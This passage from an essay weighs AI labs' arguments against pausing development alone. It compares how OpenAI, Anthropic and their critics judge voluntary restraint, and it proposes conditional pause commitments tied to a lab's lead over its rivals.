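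The companies compare their own conduct with the present race, which makes any voluntary delay look generous. For public policy, they prefer a coordinated slowdown. Altman and Brockman argue that cautious developers would fall behind without shared rules. Amodei calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely, but he doesn't say what evidence would change his mind.

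Critics use other standards of comparison. Karpf compares rules designed by the industry with rules that a government enforces. The Center for AI Safety's organisers compare Anthropic with its own earlier promise. Mowshowitz applies something closer to a fixed minimum. Amodei hopes that other companies will copy Anthropic's good practices in a "race to the top", but Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, however it compares with other companies. Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" implies that today's light regulation is better than rules shaped by a leading company. To support that view, he would also need to defend the present race.

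Unilateral restraint gets too little attention in this argument. In September, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges 'Extreme Caution' With Pace of AI* (2026) reported that Pachocki expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily. If one company pauses alone, it delays the frontier by the length of the pause or by the company's lead, whichever is shorter. If Anthropic is three months ahead and pauses for six weeks, the next level of capability arrives six weeks later. If it is two weeks ahead, the same pause delays the frontier by only two weeks, and a rival then leads for the other four.

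Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is therefore strong against a long pause but weak against one shorter than its lead over rivals. The company could promise to pause at a stated level of danger for as long as independent evaluators judged it to be ahead, and for longer if named rivals joined. It would give up far less by doing this than by keeping the promise it dropped in February. OpenAI could name its first limit now, without waiting for anyone. The limit would barely constrain OpenAI until one of its models reached it, so the penalty for crossing it would have to be in place before then.
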